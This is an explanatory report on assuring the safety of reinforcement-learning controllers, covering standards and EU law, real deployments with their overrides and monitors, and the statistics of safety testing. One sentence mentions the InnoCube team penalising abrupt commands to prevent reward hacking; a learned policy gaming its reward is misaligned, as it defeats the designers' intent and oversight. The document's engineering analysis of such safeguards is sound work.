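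The delay matters because the next edition of IEC 61508 will rely on this specification. The final vote on the third edition of Part 1, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), ended on 13 November 2026, but the edition has not yet been published. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date. In the draft scope that BSI released for comment, Part 1 applies to Class I software, and to Class II only in combination with TS 22440. The draft scope BSI shows for Part 3, the software part, is less clear because it lists all three classes without that condition.

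If the final text keeps the Part 1 wording, IEC 61508 will recognise some learned functions. A manufacturer with a Class II policy will still need TS 22440 to know what to do, and Class III policies will remain outside IEC 61508. The hardware that runs a Class III policy could receive a SIL, which a buyer might easily mistake for a rating of the policy.

### European law

Standards are more urgent when a law requires the safety they help to demonstrate. For robots sold in Europe, that law will be the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. It sets health and safety requirements for machines and requires an independent assessment for six higher-risk categories. According to the European Parliament's list, two of these involve machine learning: safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure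 safety functions, and machines with such systems built in.

The regulation also forbids a self-evolving control system from taking the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, and requires that people be able to correct the machine at all times. A conventional limiter could keep a robot arm within its movement space. For a humanoid, that space would reasonably have to include the area it might fall into.

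The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", as the consultancy Cristal Standards (2025) points out. The term might cover only systems that keep learning in service, or it might also cover systems whose parameters adapted during training and then stopped, which describes every frozen policy. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of "evolving" better, but the reasons for an outside assessment apply to both kinds of system, because a frozen network is just as hard to inspect.

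The choice of reading doesn't affect the picking arm, because its policy performs no safety function. The learned policy that lowers a humanoid to the floor does perform one. The humanoid's manufacturer has to hire an independent assessor under the broad reading, but the machine-learning categories would not require one under the narrow reading.

The EU's AI Act also sets requirements for "high-risk" AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements because the supporting standards were late. Lawmakers also changed the Act's treatment of machinery in 2026.

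| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk requirements for the uses listed in the AI Act, such as biometric identification (previously 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk requirements for AI in regulated products (previously 2 August 2027), and the latest date for new AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

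The first annex of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. For products covered by Section B, most of the Act does not apply directly, and the EU writes equivalent requirements into the sector's own rules. The laws for aircraft and cars were already in Section B, and the Omnibus moved machinery there from Section A. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine.

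The European Commission still has to write the AI requirements that will go into the Machinery Regulation, so for up to eighteen months after January 2027, a robot maker may work under the general safety requirements alone. If standards written for the AI Act appear in that time, the maker can follow them and its machine will be presumed to comply.

The Omnibus also changed the definition of a "safety component". A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. According to the preamble, automation, convenience and performance optimisation do not count, so a walking policy for a humanoid that carries boxes would not qualify on that ground. But a component also qualifies if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers people, and the walking policy clearly meets that test because its failure could make the humanoid fall on a worker.

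It is less clear how the rules apply if the policy works exactly as trained and the robot trips over a hose that its simulator never included. The manufacturer could argue that nothing failed or malfunctioned. Carmakers needed ISO 21448 because ISO 26262 left out such events, and the EU definition does not mention them separately.

Whether a frozen policy counts as "self-evolving" could also affect which AI requirements apply to it. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if the product's own law also requires an independent assessment. If the policy is not self-evolving, and nothing else about the robot calls for such an assessment, the policy could be exempt from both the assessment and the AI requirements that the Commission is due to add by August 2028.

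## Which reinforcement-learning controllers have run real machines, and what kept them safe?

While standards bodies have been drafting rules, engineers have let learned policies control a fighter jet, satellites, drones, a fusion experiment and part of a chemical plant. Some of these policies ran for about a second, and one has run for more than four years. Where a mistake could have hurt people, something other than the policy protected them. The form of that protection depended largely on how quickly a bad command could do damage.

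### A chemical plant with time to react

The longest record comes from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, that purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the level in the column steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, says conventional controllers had not fully solved this problem. The company did not want to replace those controllers where they worked well.

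The control-equipment maker Yokogawa supplied a reinforcement-learning algorithm called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP). The team built a simulator from plant data, trained the policy in it and examined its choices. If they could not explain a choice or saw no clear energy saving, they went back to training. For the next six months the policy only made recommendations, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted into the control system. The company gave the policy direct control of the process only after that period.

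The first continuous run lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. No operator had to take over, and all the product met its specification. Over the following year, the policy handled seasonal temperature changes of about 40°C and used about 40% less steam than manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced the policy's formal adoption in March 2023. Sakura says it has now run for more than four years, or about 35,000 hours, without problems related to the model. This is a satisfied customer's account, given at Yokogawa's own conference and reported in an article Yokogawa sponsored, rather than an independent fault record.

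Hand-written rules limit what the policy can command. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which act automatically when readings become dangerous, stayed active, and operators can return to conventional control at any time. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Butadiene is highly flammable, so an accident at the column could kill people, but the interlocks are there to prevent one. If they work, a bad policy wastes steam or spoils some product. The arrangement resembles the robot arm behind a light curtain, but here operators also have minutes to notice a mistake.

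The owner made the decision to use the policy. Digital Refining's *Yokogawa and JSR use AI to autonomously control a chemical plant* reports that Japan's economy ministry had selected the project for a subsidy programme on industrial safety, but a subsidy is not a safety approval.

### A fighter jet with 200 limits

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight controls. In December 2022, the school and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began flying it with learned programs. By September 2023, these programs were flying it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the teams changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other, nose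 to nose, at 1,200 miles an hour, which put them little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed.

The agents learned in simulation. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the developers, describes a league in which the best agents fought increasingly strong opponents in millions of simulated dogfights a day. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, said the simulations in which agents first beat human pilots had no rules to stop them exceeding the F-16's structural limits. Engineers added those rules shortly before the live flights, according to Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024). Pilots then found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively when lining up a gunshot, so the engineers built a pilot's rule of thumb for closing speed into the training.

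The main protection was an older system of "safety trips". According to The Air Current, it was proven in the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. The teams did not change this system when they installed the agents. Because it works the same way whatever the agent has learned, they could update an agent and fly it again within hours without raising airworthiness problems, as an official told the Air Force Research Laboratory. The school's chief test pilot said that every test was rated "low risk", meaning no more risk than normal F-16 flying.

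*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that the two pilots on board never had to take over. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers only 21 flights and does not show how often the agents came close to a limit.

The Air Force gave permission for experiments in this particular aircraft. The school's commandant, James Valpiani, said in April 2024 that there was no way to get flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning (Breaking Defense, *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*, 2024). The flights have continued on the same basis. In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its missile-evasion agent had flown the X-62A through more than 100 test points. Test pilots were still on board to disengage it if necessary (The Aviationist, *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion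 AI on X-62 VISTA*, 2026).

### Satellites that can safely tumble

A satellite is in one respect easier to protect than an aircraft, because it stays in orbit even if nobody steers it. InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite from the University of Würzburg and the Technical University of Berlin, turns by changing the speed of three reaction wheels. On 30 October 2025, a learned policy controlled those wheels for the first time. Once a second, it received 39 numbers and commanded a torque for each wheel. Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (*LeLaR*, 2025) trained the policy entirely in simulation with a variant of PPO. The final round of training took a billion steps, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

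The main danger was that InnoCube might spin too fast, which could strain the satellite's antennas and interfere with communications and solar power. The team therefore wrote a monitor, the Safety Cage, to run alongside the controller. It capped the speed and torque of the wheels and would switch the policy off if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second about any axis. The satellite would then tumble without any commands. Tumbling is safe for InnoCube because it has solar panels on every long side and still gains energy, whereas a humanoid robot has no such safe state to fall back on.

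The team tightened these limits after launch. By then they had already trained the first policy with no limit on how fast the satellite could turn, so they relied on the cage when they flew it. They later trained the policy further with a penalty for turning faster than 10 degrees a second. They also penalised abrupt changes of command to prevent reward hacking. Each experiment could last at most 15 minutes, for safety and power reasons.

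The cage never had to intervene, although the satellite differed from the simulator in several ways. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after start-up, and the measured wheel speed sometimes jumped by more than 150 revolutions a minute. In one series of seven turns, the policy took an average of 66 seconds to settle within 1 degree of its target, compared with 34 seconds in a simulation of the same turns.

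The policy settled every time, whereas the satellite's conventional controller met the same standard in only three of seven turns. This comparison favours the policy, because nobody had tuned the conventional controller for such accuracy. The satellite's original mission required accuracy no finer than 17 degrees. All the measurements came from the satellite's own gyroscopes, so they would not reveal a slow drift in those gyroscopes.

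The US Air Force Research Laboratory has since used a network trained by reinforcement learning to point a military satellite, which reached its target within a single orbit. Infobae's *Cómo funciona la IA que controla satélites sin intervención de humanos* (2026) calls this the first time AI had directly controlled an essential spacecraft function, but this had already happened on InnoCube the previous October. The laboratory also installed a "watchdog" to recognise unfamiliar situations and a monitor to enforce safety limits. Both ran in shadow mode, so they recorded when they would have intervened but could not take control, and did not protect the satellite during the test. Their records could show how often they would raise a false alarm.

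### A failed docking on the space station

Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot about 30 centimetres across, flies around inside the International Space Station using fans. On 27 May 2025, the US Naval Research Laboratory replaced its usual motion controller with a learned policy for about seven minutes. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues trained the policy with PPO to command the force and torque on the robot (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, 2025). NASA requires a ground check before such a flight, so the team first ran the policy on an identical robot that floated on air bearings over a granite table. There they could test only three of the six ways the robot moves in orbit.

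On the station, the policy undocked the robot, turned it and moved it forward, but the first attempt to redock failed. When the position error passed a preset threshold, the robot's software switched to the usual controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded.

This is the clearest case here of an override that worked in a real failure. However, the team suspects that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong. If so, the backup controller was using the same faulty estimate, and it may have worked only because holding still is easier than docking. The test showed that a learned policy could fly the robot, but the policy was less accurate than the usual controller throughout, so the test gave no reason to prefer a learned policy.

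### Short runs and small machines

In a tokamak, an experimental fusion reactor, magnetic coils hold a hot plasma away from the walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) let a policy set the voltages of all 19 control coils of a Swiss research tokamak 10,000 times a second. They trained the policy on 5,000 copies of a simulator for one to three days. In the experiment, a conventional controller formed the plasma and, after less than a tenth of a second, handed control to the policy, which ran for up to about a second. In the main test, the policy's typical error was 0.5% for the plasma current and less than a centimetre for the plasma's outline.

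No human could have stepped in, because in the most unstable plasma the team tried, a small vertical drift would grow nearly threefold in less than a millisecond if uncorrected. Much of the caution therefore had to go into the training. The researchers knew their simulator was inaccurate in certain conditions, so they ended the simulated run with a large penalty whenever the policy entered them. They did the same for operating limits such as the maximum coil current. These penalties trained the policy to avoid such conditions but did not guarantee that it would.

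The team dealt with a hardware fault in a similar way. The power supplies could get stuck at zero when the current in a coil changed direction, so the team added a reward term that discouraged currents near zero. The policy then learned to raise the voltage when the current reversed. Some quantities stayed slightly off target. A follow-up, *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control*, reduced this error but acknowledged that the method still had significant drawbacks compared with traditional control.

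The racing drone Swift shows that a policy can race at the level of a world champion without being safe. In June 2022 it raced three human champions on a track in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. The policy commanded the drone's total thrust and its rates of rotation, as the human pilots did by remote control. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races. It lost eight, almost a third of the total, through collisions, four with the other drone and four with a gate. It lost the other two because it was slower. The policy received no information about its opponent, and its reward favoured speed, so it took the same risks when it was far ahead as when it was behind.

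In 2026, after some difficult early flights, van Hamersveld and colleagues sent their interceptor drone towards a stationary virtual target six times. The pilot ended two of these runs just before the target by switching to a conventional flight mode. In three of the others, the drone passed through the target and then manoeuvred aggressively to get it back in view. The simulated runs had always ended at the target, so the policy had never learned what to do next. The team judged the transfer from simulation successful, but an assessor would be more worried about how the drone behaved just after passing the target.

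### Legged robots, and what counts as model-free

In 2024, Boston Dynamics added reinforcement learning to the walking software of Spot, a commercial four-legged robot used in ordinary workplaces. The learned policy guides a model predictive controller, which still plans the movements, so the system is only partly model-free. An operator can stop the robot, but it may fall if it loses power on a staircase.

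The other policies learned mostly by model-free methods. The Astrobee and InnoCube teams used PPO or a close relative, and Degrave and colleagues used maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, which is also model-free. FKDPP belongs to a family of methods developed as model-free.

Swift combined a model-free learning algorithm with models learned from data. Its developers recorded real flights and fitted statistical models to the errors in their simulated physics and in the drone's estimate of its position. They then added these models to the simulator and continued training. Much of the policy's success came from these models, which a reviewer could check.

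The X-62A agents are the hardest to classify because Shield AI used reinforcement learning "where appropriate", alongside other techniques. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes a finalist in DARPA's earlier simulated contest. That agent chose between several specialised policies, and its designers used soft actor-critic, another model-free method. Assurance for this kind of agent also requires evidence that it switches between its policies safely.

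### Permission to operate, not certification

None of these cases amounts to certification at a high assurance level. The Air Force, NASA and the research teams permitted experiments, most of them lasting seconds or minutes. ENEOS Materials adopted its policy for routine production, but the plant still relies on interlocks to prevent accidents. The greater the danger to people, the less anyone relied on the policy to prevent it. These records are therefore better evidence that the surrounding protection works than that the policies themselves are safe.

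In the table, severity means what a bad command could plausibly cause if the protection failed.

| Controller | Severity of failure | People exposed | Override or limit | Form of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Fire or release of flammable gas | Plant workers | Rule-based limits, interlocks, operators | Owner's decision to adopt it for routine use |
| X-62A | Loss of aircraft and crew | Pilots in both aircraft | Over 200 automatic limits, safety pilots | Air Force permission for test flights |
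| InnoCube | Loss of the satellite | None | Safety Cage, 15-minute limit | Experiment by the satellite's own team |
| US military satellite | Loss of the satellite | None | Monitors in shadow mode, unable to intervene | Military experiment |
| Astrobee | Collision inside the station | Astronauts | Automatic switch to the usual controller | NASA flight test after ground checks |
| Tokamak | Damage to the machine | None inside the vessel | Conventional start-up, runs of about a second | Research experiment |
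| Swift | Crash of a small drone | People near the track | Purpose-built indoor track | Research experiment |
| Interceptor drone | Crash of a small aircraft | People on the ground | Pilot's switch to a conventional mode | Research flights |
| Spot | Fall or collision | Workers nearby | Operator's stop, which may cause a fall | Commercial sale, with a dedicated standard still in draft |

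## How much testing would show that a policy is safe enough?

The ENEOS distillation policy ran for 35,000 hours without a model-related problem. By a standard statistical rule, that record excludes only rates above about one problem per 12,000 hours. For an airliner's flight controls, testing would have to exclude rates about 86,000 times lower.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per hour. The chance that a test of $t$ hours passes without one is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To show that the true rate is no higher than $\lambda$, a team tests until a controller with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of getting through:

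$$e^{-\lambda t} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

| Target rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying non-stop | A thousand simulators at 100 times real speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 2 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 3.4 years |

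A large company could afford even the last simulation. But 3.4 years without a failure would support a claim about the simulated aircraft, and that claim applies to the real aircraft only if the simulator is accurate in the conditions where failures happen.

The 95% means that a controller with a higher failure rate would have failed the test at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this controller is good enough. To state that probability, a team also needs an estimate made before the test, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains.

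A total of $3/\lambda$ is also enough only if no failures occur. If one occurs and the team leaves the controller unchanged, the required total rises to about $4.7/\lambda$. If the team retrains the controller, the count starts again from zero.

The formula assumes that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. Weather can break both assumptions, because an aircraft may fly for weeks in calm air and then meet a storm that causes several failures in an hour. A very long run without failures may therefore show only that conditions stayed easy. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled a safety monitor whose chance of failure could depend on what had just happened. As failure-free results accumulated, the confidence they could guarantee rose at first but eventually fell towards zero.

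### Why more testing and fixing doesn't close the gap

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

Butler and Finelli also considered testing faster than real time. They found that it could work for a system that makes one decision a day, but not for flight controls, which make ten or more a second. This objection is weaker now, at least for small networks. The elevator network needs very little computation, and a program can check whether each simulated flight stayed within its limits. For such a controller, simulator accuracy is a bigger obstacle than computing time.

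Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a failure-free test says about the future. If the observer knows nothing else about the system, the chance that it survives another $t$ hours after $t_0$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

The system therefore has a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. Suppose the elevator network has flown 3,000 hours without failure and an airline installs it in 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. By this formula, the fleet has about a 1% chance of completing its first year without a failure.

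Developers can also fix each fault that testing reveals and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the system had run for 22 times its estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it had run for 70 times the estimate at that point, because testing tends to expose the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini also note that a fix can introduce a new fault, which most models used for this extrapolation ignore. This risk is greater for a learned policy because retraining can change its behaviour in every situation.

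According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at SIL 4, its top level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### What driverless mileage shows

For cars, the usual benchmark is the human driver, which is a less demanding standard than 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles and record about 96 deaths, which would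 take 400 years.

Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time of Kalra and Paddock's paper. Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to RAND's figure, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths, and Waymo says it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about fatal crashes.

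The mileage is much more informative about injuries, which are more common. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million of the earlier driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. This is strong evidence that the service has been safer than human driving where it operates.

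Waymo's crash data are weaker evidence about any particular version of the software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to compare. The comparison with human drivers covers surface streets, not motorways, in cities that get little snow. Waymo uses the figures as a check after deployment and relies on a safety case to decide whether to release a new version.

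The mileage would also fall far short of an aviation target. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271 million miles is about 11 million hours. Even with no failures in that time, the record would support a failure rate no lower than about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 300 times the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner.

Waymo's crash record comes from a whole driving system rather than a model-free policy alone, so a team can't cite it as evidence for a network that steers by itself. Salako and Muhammad describe the usual structure of a self-driving system, in which separate stages locate the car, recognise objects, predict how they will move and plan a path, while a checker can reject the plan and switch to a fallback. Zhao and colleagues note that manufacturers widely add safety subsystems with simple jobs such as stopping the car. Waymo's cars can also ask a remote human for help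 in unusual situations.

### Making rare failures more common

Most simulated flights take place in conditions that any reasonable controller can handle. In importance sampling, testers make dangerous conditions more common in the simulation, then correct the results for this change.

Suppose one flight in 10,000 meets a severe gust, and the elevator network stalls the aircraft in 1% of those flights. The true failure rate is one in a million flights, but the team doesn't know this. If it simulated 10,000 ordinary flights, it would almost certainly see no failures.

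The team instead puts a severe gust into half of the 10,000 flights and sees about 50 stalls. Severe gusts are now 5,000 times too common, so each stall counts as only 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{50 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 10^{-6}$$

An ordinary simulation would need about 50 million flights to produce that many stalls. Using fewer flights depends on knowing how often severe gusts occur. If they really occur once in 1,000 flights, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. Salako and Muhammad list validated models among what such methods typically need.

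The team also has to know which conditions are likely to cause failures. Suppose the network fails in one of every 100,000 flights *without* a severe gust, because of a particular pattern of sensor noise. The true failure rate is then eleven times the estimate, and there is a 95% chance that none of the 5,000 calmer flights fails. This is a serious risk with neural networks because they can fail in ordinary conditions. The toy network pushed the nose down at a pitch error of 5 degrees but worked correctly at 8, so a test that concentrated on large errors would have missed the fault.

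Splitting, another rare-event method, estimates the chance of a failure in stages. If one flight in 100 reaches an angle of attack of 10 degrees, the team restarts many flights from those moments with new gusts. If one restarted flight in 100 reaches 12 degrees, and one in 100 of the flights restarted from there stalls, the overall chance of a stall is one in a million. A few thousand short flights can give a rough estimate. The method assumes that failures build up through the stages the team has chosen, so it would help little with a sudden wrong command at a low angle of attack.

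In adaptive stress testing, a search program, often itself a reinforcement learner, controls the gusts and sensor errors and tries to make the policy fail. It could cause a crash easily with a hurricane, so its reward also favours likely disturbances. Among the sequences $w_1, \dots, w_T$ that end in failure, it looks for the one that maximises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t)$$

where $p(w_t)$ is the probability of each disturbance. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the best score goes to the most likely route to failure. Engineers can then replay that flight and study it.

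The method finds failures efficiently but does not measure how often they happen. If the search finds no failures, the policy may be sound, or the search may have been poor. The method also relies on the assumed disturbance probabilities, and its search may exploit a simulator error, just as the policy can.

Teams can also extrapolate from near misses. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators set an acceptable failure probability and that developers check it with a tool called RoMA. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records how close a classifier comes to a wrong answer each time. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and estimates the probability of a wrong answer. On networks small enough for an exact count, the estimates were within 1% of the exact value.

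Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores do not always follow a bell curve, even after a mathematical adjustment. An error in the assumed shape matters most in the far tail, where one-in-a-billion failures lie. RoMA also evaluates one output at a time, whereas a stall usually results from a series of commands.

### Starting with some confidence

A team usually has some evidence about a policy's safety before testing it. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few people can justify one. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than $\varepsilon$". They consider every prior distribution that fits the statement and use the one that gives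 the most pessimistic answer.

For a test without failures, the worst case is a controller that either only just achieves $\varepsilon$ or is only just worse than the rate $p$ that the team wants to claim. If the team starts with confidence $\theta$ in $\varepsilon$ and wants to end with confidence $c$ in $p$, the length of the test is about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln\frac{c}{1-c} - \ln\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}}{p - \varepsilon}$$

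Zhao and colleagues applied the method to the human death rate. If a manufacturer is 90% sure before testing that its car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, it needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. If it is only 10% sure before testing, it needs 476 million miles, which is more than the RAND rule requires.

The same formula shows that this helps little at 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the elevator team is 90% sure that its network achieves 10⁻¹¹, it still needs about 755 million failure-free hours, or 86,000 years. To finish in 10,000 hours, it would have to be almost exactly 95% sure before testing, so the flights would add practically nothing. The safety argument would depend on the evidence for that initial confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem, verified by conventional methods, could provide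 it.

A calculation can also be less conservative than it looks if the test records leave out detail. Salako and Muhammad studied a monitor that can fail by missing a hazard or by raising a false alarm. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the calculated confidence may recover after a modest number of further successes. When they distinguished the two kinds of failure, one version of the analysis required about a thousand times more successes, and in another no number of successes could restore confidence. A team testing a policy should therefore record what went wrong in each failure, since a stall and an uncomfortable bump require different responses.

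### How engineers check a simulator

Engineers usually check a simulator's component models first, against measurements of the wing in a wind tunnel and the actuator on a test bench. They then feed the simulator the elevator commands recorded on a real flight and compare the resulting motion with the aircraft's. Finally, they fly the same policy through the same manoeuvres in the simulator and the aircraft.

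The last comparison is necessary because feedback changes the effect of an error. If the simulated elevator is 10% too powerful, the policy may compensate so well that nobody notices. A small error in the simulated control delay may be barely visible when engineers replay recorded commands, yet make the real aircraft oscillate once the policy responds to the errors its own commands cause. A good match proves little if engineers used the same flights to adjust the simulator, so the comparison must use different ones.

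The zero-failure rule also limits how well flight tests can validate a simulator. If a team makes 300 real flights and the simulator predicts every one acceptably, then at 95% confidence the simulator could still be badly wrong in up to one flight in 100. A simulated failure rate of one in a billion would therefore come from a simulator that the team has checked only to one in 100. More flights lower that limit slowly, and few of them will go near the stall, where accuracy matters most.

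Real projects have found gaps between simulation and flight that are large enough to matter. InnoCube took about twice as long to settle after a turn as it did in simulation, and Bøhn and colleagues' aircraft rolled unevenly because of the exaggerated propeller twist. Both policies still worked, so their teams could reasonably call the transfer a success. But these flights tested ordinary performance, and if a simulator is wrong by a factor of two about settling time, there is no reason to trust its estimate of how likely a very rare stall is.

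### What domain randomisation establishes

Domain randomisation varies the simulated machine's mass, drag and control delay during training, which should make the policy tolerate errors in those values. Varying them in testing shows how sensitive the policy is to such errors.

This evidence covers only what the team chose to vary. A reaction wheel on InnoCube could ignore commands just after start-up, and no range of simulated masses or friction values would have produced that fault. The real machine's values may also fall outside the chosen range, so the team still has to measure them.

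A subtler mistake is to average over the simulated aircraft. Suppose a policy flies 999 of 1,000 randomised aircraft perfectly and crashes the remaining one on every flight. The average failure rate is one in 1,000 flights. But a real aircraft has the same aerodynamics from one flight to the next. If it resembles the bad case, it will crash on its first flight, and so will every other aircraft of the same design. Averaging over gusts makes sense because they vary from flight to flight. For fixed properties that engineers don't know exactly, the team should report the results for each simulated aircraft separately and investigate the worst.

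### Evidence belongs to one frozen policy

A training program produces a different policy for each seed, the number that determines its random draws. Two of these policies may earn the same average return but behave differently in states that both rarely visited.

Several successful training runs are therefore only weak evidence that the next one will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, the expected chance of another success is $(n+1)/(n+2)$ for an observer with no other information. If ten seeds all produce acceptable policies, the eleventh has a 92% chance of doing so. That figure is useful for planning a project but far too low to justify installing the eleventh policy without testing it.

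Choosing the best seed by its test results can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a team trains twenty policies from different random seeds, each of which fails in 1% of flights, and tests each on 300 flights. Each policy has only a 5% chance of passing without a failure, which is why 300 clean flights normally rule out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence. But the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is about 63%, so the team has to choose its policy first and then test it on new flights.

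A team might instead install three policies trained from different seeds and use the middle command. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli warn against assuming independence, citing an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of a program ran a million test cases. Coincident failures were much more common than they would have been if failures were independent. Policies that share a simulator and a reward have even more in common than those programs did. If two of the policies failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

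Test hours add up as long as the policy is frozen. After retraining, the old hours count only as far as the team can show that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version would need after the original car had completed its 69 million miles. If the manufacturer is 99% sure that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, it needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If it is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the original version needed.

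## What can be proved mathematically about a learned policy?

A mathematical proof, unlike a test, covers every state in a specified region. However, it applies only to the property that engineers wrote down and to the equations they used to model the aircraft. Control engineers have relied on such proofs for decades, but most are harder to obtain for a neural policy.

### Stability margins

A feedback loop can make errors grow. If the elevator responds too strongly or too late, each correction overshoots and the aircraft pitches up and down in widening swings. Engineers use two margins to measure how far a conventional loop is from this instability. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response could strengthen before the swings start to grow. The phase margin is the extra lag that could be added before the same thing happens, measured in degrees, where a full up-and-down cycle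 is 360 degrees.

Aircraft designers commonly ask for a gain margin of 2 and a phase margin of 45 degrees. The gain margin means the aircraft would remain stable if the elevator were up to twice as powerful as the designers believed. The phase margin lets commands arrive up to an eighth of a cycle late, which is 0.15 seconds if the critical oscillation has a period of 1.2 seconds. These margins cover either error alone, but not both at once.

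These calculations assume a linear controller, in which twice the error produces twice the correction. A neural network is not linear, but an engineer can treat its slope at one state as the gain and calculate the margins there. Those margins may not reveal faults at other states. In the coverage example, the faulty five-unit network has a slope of 1 at zero pitch error, the same as the correct network, so both have the same margins there. But between 4 and 5 degrees the faulty network's slope is −19, so a growing error makes the command weaken and then reverse. Between 5 and 6 degrees its slope is 21, far beyond a gain margin of 2.

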